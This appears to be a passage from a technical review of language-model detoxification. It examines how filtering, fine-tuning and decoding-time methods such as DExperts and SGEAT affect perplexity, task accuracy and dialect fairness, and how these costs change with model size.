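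The judge is told to assess only language quality and to ignore facts and relevance. This should reduce the risk that pleasant content earns a higher fluency score, but ADLM's sentence about Ms. Granger could also score well. A study using this rubric therefore needs to measure separately whether the text stays on topic. The rubric doesn't mention repetition, so a judge could give full marks to one perfect sentence written five times. Macocco and colleagues' 2026 study of steering used a rubric that gives repetitive text the lowest score. The same judge model could therefore rank the same methods differently under the two rubrics.

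Direct evidence on the reliability of model judges is limited. The 85% match between model and human scores in the steering study is encouraging, but a judge that gave every text the same score would also match often if human raters gave most texts that score.

A judge model can rate thousands of texts, which nearly removes the sampling error that weakens the human studies, but it does not remove bias. If the judge gives higher scores to the bland, polished style that some detoxification methods produce, rating more texts will only make the wrong result look more certain. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of texts from the base and detoxified models, then seeing whether the judge's scores differ from theirs in the same direction and by the same amount for both models.

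## How much accuracy is lost on downstream tasks?

A detoxified model may write good sentences that are more often false, and ratings of language quality alone won't detect this, whether they come from people or judge models. Researchers therefore also give the base model and the detoxified model the same questions and compare how many each gets right. Held-out perplexity captures some of the loss, since a model that has lost a fact will predict text about it badly. But most tokens depend more on grammar and nearby words than on facts, so a loss of knowledge may barely change the average. Wang and colleagues measured both perplexity and task accuracy, and called average accuracy across their tasks "utility".

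### Choosing an answer without writing one

Many of these tests are multiple choice, and the model usually generates no text. The software appends each candidate answer to the question and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(a_t\mid \text{question},a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The candidate answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Some tests first divide the score by the answer's length, because every extra token lowers the total. The prompt contains no solved examples in a zero-shot test and several in a few-shot test.

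Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the candidate answers. If a method made every answer a thousand times less probable, perplexity would rise sharply but accuracy would stay the same. A much smaller distortion can change which answer the model picks if it affects one answer more than another.

Suppose the prompt is "To keep bread fresh," and the candidates are "wrap it in a clean cloth" and "leave it under running water". The base model gives them scores of −9.0 and −11.0, so it chooses correctly. Now suppose we apply DExperts with α = 2, and the anti-expert gives each of the six words in the correct answer 1.2 times the probability that the expert does, while both give the same probabilities to the words in the wrong answer. If we ignore the final rescaling, each word of the correct answer loses 2 × ln 1.2, or about 0.36, so its total score falls to −11.2. The model now chooses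 the wrong answer, although both answers are fluent and neither is toxic.

### Nine tasks at 1.3 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues tested their models zero-shot on nine tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model in percent. DAPT is the copy fine-tuned on non-toxic text. Their version of DExperts used DAPT as the expert and a copy fine-tuned on toxic web documents as the anti-expert.

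| Task | What the model decides | Guessing | Base model | DAPT (expert) | Toxic copy (anti-expert) | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Which of four endings fits a passage | 25 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 30.5 |
| PIQA | Which of two methods achieves an everyday goal | 50 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 52.6 |
| RACE | Which of four answers to a reading question is right | 25 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 25.3 |
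| LAMBADA | What the last word of a passage is | About 0 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 58.0 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns an ambiguous sentence refers to | 50 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 53.4 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 50 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| ANLI | Whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or neither | 33 | 34.3 | 33.7 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| HANS | Whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
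| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 49.7 |
| Average | | 37 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 46.2 |

Fine-tuning on non-toxic text caused no visible loss of accuracy. The average score rose by 0.4 points, but this is not good evidence of an improvement, because more than half of the gain comes from WiC, where the base model had scored slightly below chance.

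DExperts lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points. Wang and colleagues give the loss as 9.4% in their text, but in their table that figure is for DExperts combined with SGEAT. That combination averaged 44.9% and scored 50.0% on PIQA, which is chance level.

The average understates the damage because the base model was already close to guessing on ANLI, HANS and WiC, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. On the other six tasks, average accuracy falls 12.2 points, from 59.4% to 47.2%. Guessing would average about 33% on those six, so DExperts removed nearly half of the base model's lead over guessing. BoolQ's score isn't reassuring either, because about 62% of its correct answers are "yes" and a model that always answered yes would do as well as the base model.

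Gains on some tasks can also offset losses on others in an average. After fine-tuning on online comments that annotators had marked as non-toxic, the model's average accuracy was 54.6%, slightly above the base model's. Its accuracy fell by 4.1 points on LAMBADA but rose by 2.8 on HellaSwag and 2.4 on BoolQ. The fine-tuning also raised held-out perplexity.

### Why DExperts did worse than any of its parts

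The base model, the expert and the anti-expert each averaged at least 54% on their own, so all three still had the knowledge that the tasks require. The loss must come from the way DExperts combines them. For a candidate answer, the combined score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{new}}=\text{score}_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\text{score}_{\text{expert}}-\text{score}_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

apart from the rescaling at each token. The two helpers were about equally accurate, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels what they both know about the correct answer. What remains is the difference in style between toxic and non-toxic documents, which has little to do with whether an answer is right. Multiplying that difference by α can make it larger than the base model's preference for the correct answer.

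Answer length may explain why some tasks lost much more accuracy than others. HellaSwag, PIQA and RACE lost between 15 and 26 points, and their answers are several words or whole sentences long, so the distortion can add up over many tokens. LAMBADA, which requires a single word, lost only 5.9 points. In the bread example, the distortion divides the probability of the six-word answer by about 9, but it would divide the probability of a one-word answer by only 1.44.

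Wang and colleagues conclude that DExperts makes the 1.3-billion-parameter model worse than an untreated model of 126 million parameters. The averages narrowly support this, at 46.2% for the larger model with DExperts and 46.7% for the small one, but the two models fail at different tasks. The small model gets only 41.7% on LAMBADA, compared with 58.0% for the larger model with DExperts, but it reaches 64.3% on PIQA, where the larger one scores barely above chance. DExperts mainly impairs the larger model's ability to compare longer answers.

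### Should a decoding-time method take these tests?

A reasonable objection to the DExperts result is that a developer who wants to rank fixed answers can switch the method off and get the original 54.3% back, since such a test generates no text to detoxify. Wang and colleagues in effect treat rejection sampling this way. Its accuracy is also 54.3% because the filter isn't used in the test, just as it isn't used when measuring perplexity.

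The test conditions probably also differed from how people would use DExperts. When generating text, DExperts chooses only among tokens in the base model's nucleus. Giving every other token zero probability would have made its held-out perplexity infinite, but Wang and colleagues report 19.87. They must therefore have left out this restriction when they measured perplexity, and presumably did the same for the tasks.

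Switching the method off is harder in a chatbot, where questions arrive mixed with other prompts. The same detoxification applies to a user who asks how to keep bread fresh and a user who is trying to provoke an insult. If DExperts makes wrong answers more probable, some users will receive them. A developer could add a classifier that decides when to apply the method, but the classifier's mistakes would then count among the method's drawbacks.

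Some forms of fine-tuning share this option with decoding-time methods. They train a small set of added weights, such as the adapters that Wang and colleagues tested, and leave the original weights unchanged, so a developer can remove the added ones.

The 46.2% figure is good evidence that DExperts distorts the probabilities of harmless text, but it probably isn't a good estimate of how many more wrong answers a user would get. The fairest test would be to have the complete system, including its safeguards, write an answer and then check whether that answer is correct.

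### LAMBADA after filtering the training data

A developer cannot switch off a pretraining data filter after training, because the model never learned from the text the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues tested their filtered models on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. People can guess the word from the whole passage but not from its final sentence alone, so a model needs to use the wider context.

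| Model | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 50.1% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.2 | 48.5% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.1 | 43.9% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.05 | 34.9% |
| 417 million, unfiltered | 41.9% |

The strictest filter lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, or about 30% of the unfiltered model's score. Welbl and colleagues call the effect of filtering moderate, which fits the mildest filter much better than the strictest.

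Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced LAMBADA accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the loss hardly changed on the least toxic web documents and rose only slightly on Wikipedia. One possible reason is that the novels LAMBADA draws on contain dialogue, quarrels and informal language, and web documents with similar content are more likely to score above 0.1. If so, the filter removed much of the text that would have helped the model with fiction, and the loss on Wikipedia or very clean web pages would not reflect this.

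Fine-tuning on non-toxic web text (DAPT) had no such effect on Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose LAMBADA accuracy was 63.9% before and 64.1% after. The two papers use different models and training data, but the contrast makes sense because DAPT starts from a model already trained on the unfiltered text and trains it only briefly on the clean documents.

### Mistral-7B and contrastive perplexity

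Later papers applied similar tests to larger models. Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on pairs of harmless and toxic paraphrases. An uncensored language model wrote both kinds. For each original sentence, training increases the quantity

$$J=\frac{\sum_{x\in P}e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}{\sum_{x\in P}e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}+w\sum_{x\in N}e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}$$

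P is the set of harmless paraphrases, N is the toxic set, φ(x) is the model's perplexity on sentence x, and c is the average perplexity of the harmless set. The weight w is 1 or slightly more. J is high when the harmless paraphrases have similar perplexities and the toxic set's perplexities are far from theirs.

Suppose two harmless paraphrases have perplexities of 10 and 12, so c is 11, and a toxic paraphrase has a perplexity of 11.5. With w = 1, J is 0.55. If training raises the toxic sentence's perplexity to 15, J rises to 0.98. Because the paraphrases share a meaning, the model should learn to avoid the abusive wording but not the subject, as Klein and Nabi intend.

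The toxicity of Mistral-7B's continuations, as measured by the HateBERT classifier, fell from 33.1% to 4.3%. Klein and Nabi then tested the model on ten tasks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, science exam questions, the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.7%. It changed by no more than one point on eight of the tasks, but fell from 31% to 29% on LogiQA, a logic test, and from 71% to 68% on TriviaQA.

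This is a small loss of accuracy for such a large fall in toxicity. The three-point drop on TriviaQA still matters, because the model has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list, which is closer to how people use it. Perplexity also changed little on WikiText-2, from 7.20 to 7.27, but it rose by 18% on the paper's own set of non-toxic sentences. The objective allows this because it compares each sentence with the harmless set's current average, which can drift upwards without penalty.

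Klein and Nabi also report that an instruction-tuned version of Mistral lost little accuracy, but their table lists this model only after detoxification, so readers can't check how much it lost.

Mistral-7B scored 60% on HellaSwag, barely higher than the 56.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for a model about a fifth of its size. The two teams may have accounted for answer length differently when scoring. As with perplexity, the useful number is the change from the base model within one paper.

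### MMLU and GSM8K in 2026

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question and 57 subjects from law to physics. In the paper's method, SRD, the model produces its own training data. It first lists words that tend to appear in its toxic output. When it later generates one of these words, it judges whether the sentence containing it is toxic and, if so, rewrites the sentence. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the rewritten sentences to the originals.

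| Model | Toxic outputs | MMLU accuracy | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% → 20.0% | 47.5% → 47.6% | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% → 21.5% | 46.0% → 47.4% | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% → 8.0% | 35.3% → 39.6% | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% → 13.7% | 60.5% → 63.2% | 2.11 → 4.82 |

MMLU accuracy did not fall for any of the four models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data preserves accuracy, since fine-tuning Qwen on two outside datasets lowered its accuracy to about 58%. But the same datasets slightly raised Llama 3's accuracy, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

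The gains are harder to explain than the absence of losses. Llama 3.2 gained 4.3 points, although learning to rewrite insults shouldn't teach a model any law or physics. The base models scored well below the results their developers publish, so the test may have understated what they knew. Fine-tuning could then have raised accuracy just by changing how the models respond to the question format. Accuracy also varied by up to two points with the amount of training data, and not always in the same direction, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence of a real gain or loss.

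On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 fell from 86% to 85% and Qwen rose from 85% to 86%. All four scores are whole percentages, which suggests either rounding or a small sample. If the sample was only 100 problems, each change is a difference of one correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detoxification affects a model's ability to recognise abuse, using 10,000 tweets labelled for implicit hate speech. Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but its AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the accuracy gain therefore probably comes from a change in how readily the model labels tweets hateful. Still, the results show no sign of the decline that Welbl and colleagues saw after filtering, perhaps because SRD exposes the model to abusive text during training, while filtering removes it.

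### A decoding-time method that keeps its accuracy

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, changed the final hidden state, which the model uses to compute its token scores. They had the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, found the tokens that made the continuations toxic, and worked out which directions in the final hidden state most affected the probability of those tokens. During generation, their method removes part of the hidden state's component along these directions (half of that component for Mistral-7B).

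Accuracy is the average over seven tasks, including HellaSwag, BoolQ, WinoGrande and two sets of science questions. Toxicity is the average score from the Detoxify classifier on the challenge set of RealToxicityPrompts. The table also includes two earlier methods, DETOX and EigenShift.

| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.4% | 7.71 | 69.6% |
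| Singh and colleagues' method | 31.4% | 9.19 | 70.0% |
| DETOX | 34.8% | 8.94 | 70.1% |
| EigenShift | 34.6% | 11.60 | 66.3% |

This decoding-time method was switched on throughout the tests and lost no accuracy on average, which weakens the objection that these tests are inherently unfair to such methods. The tests could also detect damage, since EigenShift lost 3.3 points for a similar reduction in toxicity. GPT-2 Medium's stable accuracy doesn't show whether detoxification harms accuracy, because the method barely changed the model's toxicity (from 54.3% to 53.9%).

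Singh and colleagues' table shows that their method raises perplexity by 19% for Mistral-7B and by 36% for a fine-tuned version of it, although their conclusion states that the method does not increase perplexity. The fine-tuned version's accuracy stayed at 68.6%. The method can evidently make ordinary text less predictable to the model without changing which of a few fixed answers it ranks first.

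In another variant, a classifier applies the intervention only when it predicts toxicity. On Mistral-7B, this lowered toxicity further, to 28.6%, and reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.19 to 8.58. That is still 11% above the base model's perplexity, so the classifier probably triggers the intervention on some harmless passages.

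## Does an average hide losses on the language of particular groups?

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text far more often when it covers certain subjects or is written in certain dialects, so detoxification damages a model's handling of those subjects and dialects more than the rest. If they make up only a small part of the test text, average perplexity and accuracy will hardly change.

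### Why classifiers flag harmless text

The errors begin in the labelled comments. Xu and colleagues point out that crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English (AAE) often mislabel it as toxic. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in others. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

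Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of AAE tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans. Those rates alone don't prove bias, because the tweets may also differ in content.

The evidence on identity words is more direct. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations by Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model, but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 for toxicity. After the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. As real abuse becomes rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, and further detoxification increasingly removes harmless text.

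Detoxification based on such labels can therefore make the word "gay" less probable in "My brother is gay and lives in Leeds" as well as in an insult.

An average can hide even severe damage to a model's handling of one group's language. African American English makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4. If detoxification tripled perplexity on those documents and changed nothing else, their loss would rise by 1.10, but the average loss would rise by only 0.0008, enough to move an overall perplexity of 10 to 10.008.

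### Perplexity on paired tweets

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each kind of text separately. They detoxified GPT-2 medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and rejection sampling, using labelled comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset. They tested the models on AAE tweets paired with WAE versions of the same content, and on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that each contained at least one of 26 identity words.

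PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity words. These are loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token, so the damage was about twice as large on the tweets with identity words. DAPT and GeDi also raised perplexity disproportionately on AAE tweets and tweets with identity words. Xu and colleagues gave no perplexity for rejection sampling, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

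The true disparity may be larger, because the non-toxic tweets were selected using Perspective API. This will have excluded some harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flags because they are written in AAE or mention identity groups, and these are the tweets detoxification is most likely to affect.

Even before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) also reports that models are worse at filling in missing words in AAE, with the largest differences for verb phrases.

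As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength setting, ω, the ratio of AAE to WAE perplexity rose from about 3 to nearly 400. Because ω is an exponent, the effect of a small but consistent classifier error grows quickly as ω increases. If the classifier gives an ordinary AAE word a non-toxic probability of 0.4 and its alternatives 0.5, the word's relative weight falls by a factor of 1.25 at ω = 1, about 9 at ω = 10 and about 87 at ω = 20.

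The ratio of 400 comes from the strong end of the range, so it is better evidence that stronger detoxification widens the gap than of how much damage occurs in normal use. Xu and colleagues set ω to only 0.3 for the main perplexity comparison, far below GeDi's default.

### Crowdworkers' ratings by dialect

Xu and colleagues also had people judge the models' writing. They used the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts, and each model generated 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the base model for toxicity, topicality, fluency and style.

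All four methods reduced toxicity, but the crowdworkers rated every method except DAPT less fluent than the base model. More than 80% found GeDi less topical. Ratings were consistently lower on AAE prompts than on WAE prompts. The drop was largest for topicality, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often on AAE prompts.

Two prompts, one in WAE and one in AAE, describe the same confrontation with a man who is disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the WAE prompt with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Both continuations are poor, but the AAE one is barely intelligible.

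Each comparison is imprecise because it uses at most 50 prompts per dialect for each method. For example, if raters preferred GeDi on 20% of WAE prompts and 10% of AAE prompts, the difference would be about 1.4 times its standard error. The consistent pattern across methods and questions is stronger evidence than any one result.

The prompts may also have differed in more than dialect. In the example above, the AAE version contains a racial slur, used as a casual word for a man, where the WAE version has "guy". Some of the lower quality may come from how the methods handle slurs rather than from how they handle the dialect's grammar or spelling. People who use the word this way would still get lower-quality text.

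### Losses by group after data filtering

Welbl and colleagues measured how much the loss on text about different groups rose when they filtered the training data. They used BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, with 3,204 about actors and 7,657 about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent.

The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for women, which created a gap. It also raised the loss more for the three minority groups than for European Americans. The largest increase was for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted sentences about them best (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans). Comparing only the filtered model's losses could therefore miss which group's loss rose most.

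They also tested the models on TwitterAAE, a dataset of tweets with dialect labels estimated by a classifier. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, equivalent to perplexities of 252 and 118. Filtering widened this gap too.

Welbl and colleagues then used these tweets as prompts. The table compares Perspective API's results with human toxicity ratings of 100 continuations per model and dialect. Standard errors are in brackets.

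| Model | Toxicity probability, AAE prompts | Toxicity probability, WAE prompts | Human toxicity rating, AAE prompts | Human toxicity rating, WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

The filtered model is still much more toxic in response to AAE by the automatic measure, but the human ratings are similar for both dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on the classifier alone. The standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate difference between dialects. The two measures also aren't equivalent, because toxicity probability counts the worst of several continuations. But the raters had no instructions about dialect, which would, if anything, make them more likely to misjudge AAE as toxic.

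### Biased labels or unfamiliar text?

Xu and colleagues say that part of the rise in perplexity may also come from a change of text type, because they trained the detoxification methods on online comments but tested them on tweets.

The paired tweets only partly control for this. Both versions are tweets with the same content, but AAE is probably rarer than WAE in the comments. Fine-tuning on the comments could therefore damage AAE more, even if every toxicity label were correct. This applies most directly to DAPT, which changes the model's weights. PPLM and GeDi don't change GPT-2's weights, but their classifiers may still be less accurate on a dialect that is rare in their training data.

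Welbl and colleagues trained both the filtered and unfiltered models from scratch on C4, without fine-tuning on comments, and tested them on the same tweets, so the larger increase for AAE must come from filtering. Filtering also hurt predictions on sentences about women more than on sentences about men. A difference in text type cannot explain that gap, since all those sentences come from Wikipedia.

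Over-flagging therefore seems to be a cause, although it is unclear how much it contributes to Xu and colleagues' figures. Filtering also shrinks the training data, which could hurt performance on rare dialects regardless of what the filter removes. Neither paper reports the most useful controls, which would be fine-tuning on comments chosen without regard to toxicity and training on a random sample of C4 the same size as the filtered version.

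### Filters and guardrails in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly examined the filters instead of training new models on the filtered text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training corpora for AAE, which they call African American Language, and found that it made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Of the 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

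By their counts, the word list that C4's creators used to remove obscene pages cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. Documents classified as AAE were hit much harder, falling from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Welbl and colleagues trained their "unfiltered" model on C4 after this step, so their comparison leaves out any damage the list had already done.

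However, the dialect classifier behind these counts is unreliable on web pages. Native speakers found features of AAE in only 45% of the C4 texts that it gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 of being AAE, and in 23% of those it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Deas and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 in the main filter test, so some filters may have been right to reject much of this "AAE" as junk.

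In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tracked mentions of named people in web text instead of classifying dialect. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| FastText classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
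| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

Some of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Perspective API removed very little and treated men and women almost equally, but its threshold was 0.8, whereas Welbl and colleagues filtered at 0.2 or below. They note that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce the classifier's bias focus on higher scores, so a low threshold may be more aggressive and less fair.

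Toxicity filters may not be the main cause of poor coverage for every group. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found no significant correlation between the toxicity scores of sentences containing a term and how well language models predicted them. Quality scores did correlate with prediction, and the paper suggests that quality filters may be responsible. Quality filters removed more text than toxicity filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, cutting between 11% and 45% of mentions, although men lost more than women. But sentences that a filter rates as poor quality may be harder for any model to predict, whatever the filter removed.

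*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to guardrails, classifiers that check a model's prompts or output during use, much as rejection sampling does. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The rates were 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men. Two other guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, showed the same pattern.

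These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had already flagged, so they don't measure how often a guardrail would block text about these groups overall. They suggest that guardrails are more likely to flag text about these groups once a filter has flagged it. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. But the sample included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often guardrails are wrong in general.

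### Attempts to reduce the disparity

Better labels are the most obvious remedy. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that relabelling AAE examples reduced a classifier's dialect bias more than automatic methods did. In a harder test on tweets by people who had stated their race, most of the automatic methods left the gap in flagging rates between African American and white authors about the same, and one widened it.

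Yang and colleagues tried to correct the language model instead. They found that DExperts reduced toxicity the most but amplified social bias, so they designed UDDIA to address both problems. On simple prompts, its debiasing component reduced the difference in toxicity between continuations about different racial groups from 13.67 to 2.70 on their scale, and output perplexity fell slightly. On more varied prompts, the difference fell only from 9.90 to 6.52. Neither result shows whether the model can understand the language these groups use.

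Understanding African American English (AAE) matters even if a chatbot never writes in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A detoxified model could meet that preference and still misunderstand what those users write. Testing for this requires AAE prompts and separate results for each dialect.

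## Does the cost grow with model size?

Many of the experiments above used models with fewer than two billion parameters, and damage to a small model may not predict damage to a large one. Wang and colleagues tested this by detoxifying five models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same English text.

Before detoxification, the five models were almost equally toxic. Their toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts was between 57% and 59%, although held-out perplexity fell from 17.76 for the smallest model to 6.27 for the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data, not model size. The similar starting points also make it easier to compare detoxification across sizes, because no model had much more toxicity to remove than another.

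### Training a model on its own text

Wang and colleagues applied two kinds of fine-tuning at every model size. DAPT trains the model on 150,000 web documents, while their own method, SGEAT, trains it on documents it generates itself.

In the version of SGEAT that the researchers tested at all five sizes, the model first writes 100,000 documents without a prompt. The researchers score these with Perspective API and split each of the 25,000 least toxic documents in half. The model then writes four continuations of each first half, which gives 100,000 new documents. The researchers keep the 50,000 least toxic of these and fine-tune the model on them for three passes.

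"Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models" gives two reasons why training a model on its own text should need less data than DAPT. First, a model's own text covers what it is most likely to write. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.98 on its self-generated documents, compared with 7.93 on the web corpus that DAPT draws on. Second, a model normally learns by predicting human text, but in use it continues its own. Training on its own text reduces this mismatch, called exposure bias. A method that uses fewer documents and stays close to the model's existing behaviour might also do less damage.

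At every model size, SGEAT reduced toxicity more than DAPT with a third as many documents, but it also raised held-out perplexity more. The sampling rule may be partly responsible. The model generates its training documents using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which excludes the least probable tokens at each step. A model trained on such text learns to give unusual words even less probability, which raises its perplexity on human writing that uses them.

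The quality of the generated text also affects how much perplexity rises. When Wang and colleagues trained the 126-million-parameter model on documents written by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its perplexity rose by 5.6%, compared with 10.1% when they trained it on its own documents. Expected maximum toxicity fell slightly less, to 0.41 instead of 0.39.

They also fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of SGEAT and DAPT documents, which gave an expected maximum toxicity of 0.46 and a perplexity of 10.67. They suggest that this is a better trade-off, but a straight line between the results for the two separate methods gives a slightly lower perplexity, about 10.60, at the same toxicity. Mixing therefore offers a compromise but no clear improvement.

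### Results at five sizes

The table shows each model before and after SGEAT. Average accuracy covers the same nine tasks as before.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% → 30% | 17.76 → 19.55 | 10.1% | 46.7% → 46.3% | 41.7% → 41.5% |
| 357 million | 58% → 36% | 13.18 → 14.39 | 9.2% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 54.1% → 53.0% |
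| 1.3 billion | 59% → 37% | 10.18 → 11.19 | 9.9% | 54.3% → 54.4% | 63.9% → 63.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% → 38% | 7.86 → 8.91 | 13.4% | 60.0% → 59.1% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| 530 billion | 59% → 43% | 6.27 → 7.86 | 25.4% | 64.6% → 62.6% | 76.9% → 71.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more effort to detoxify, and describe the increases in perplexity as slight. The largest model's perplexity rises by 1.59 points, compared with 1.79 for the smallest. But the largest model starts from a much lower perplexity, so its proportional increase is two and a half times that of the smallest.

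Detoxification reduced toxicity less and raised perplexity more in the largest model than in the smallest. Toxicity probability fell by 27 percentage points at 126 million parameters and by 16 at 530 billion. For each point of reduction, perplexity rose by about 0.4% in the smallest model and 1.6% in the largest.

Human ratings also show a smaller reduction in toxicity for the largest model than for the smallest. Five crowdworkers rated the most toxic of 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, SGEAT lowered the smallest model's average from 0.42 to 0.32, but the largest model's only from 0.42 to 0.38. Differences of a few hundredths may be partly noise, since two detoxified versions of the 8.3-billion-parameter model had the same Perspective API score but human ratings that differed by 0.03.

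The cost grows less steadily with model size than a comparison of the smallest and largest models suggests. Perplexity rose by about 10% in each of the three smallest models, and toxicity fell by 21 or 22 points in each of the three middle ones. Most of the increase in cost comes between 8.3 billion and 530 billion parameters, a 64-fold difference in size with no model in between. One unusual result for the largest model could therefore account for much of the trend.

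DAPT also raised perplexity much more in the largest model, by 17% compared with 1% to 3% in the four smaller ones. It lowered toxicity probability by 20 points in the smallest model but by only 10 in the largest. The two methods used different documents, so the larger rise in perplexity at 530 billion parameters isn't limited to self-generated text. But both methods updated the same base model, and Wang and colleagues used half the learning rate for it that they used for the smaller models. A lower rate might explain why toxicity fell less, but it would normally limit the rise in perplexity.

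After detoxification with SGEAT, the 530-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.86, the same as the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model. Detoxification therefore cancelled the perplexity gain from making the model 64 times larger. However, the larger model's average accuracy was still 2.6 points higher.

The drop in LAMBADA accuracy is closer to the pattern seen in perplexity. SGEAT lowered the largest model's accuracy by 5.1 points, leaving it only 0.2 points ahead of the detoxified 8.3-billion-parameter model. With DAPT, it fell behind the smaller model, at 70.7% compared with 72.5%. SGEAT also lowered the largest model's accuracy by 5.6 points on BoolQ, but by only about one point each on HellaSwag and PIQA.

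Small models also have less accuracy to lose. Before detoxification, the smallest model scored less than 10 points above chance and the largest almost 28 points above it. SGEAT removed about 4% of the smallest model's margin above chance and 7% of the largest model's. The relative loss still grows with model size, but less steeply than the absolute loss, which rises from 0.4 to 2.0 points.

### More data, more training or adapters

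Wang and colleagues tried to improve the result for the 530-billion-parameter model by doubling the number of documents, by training for five passes instead of three, and by using adapters.

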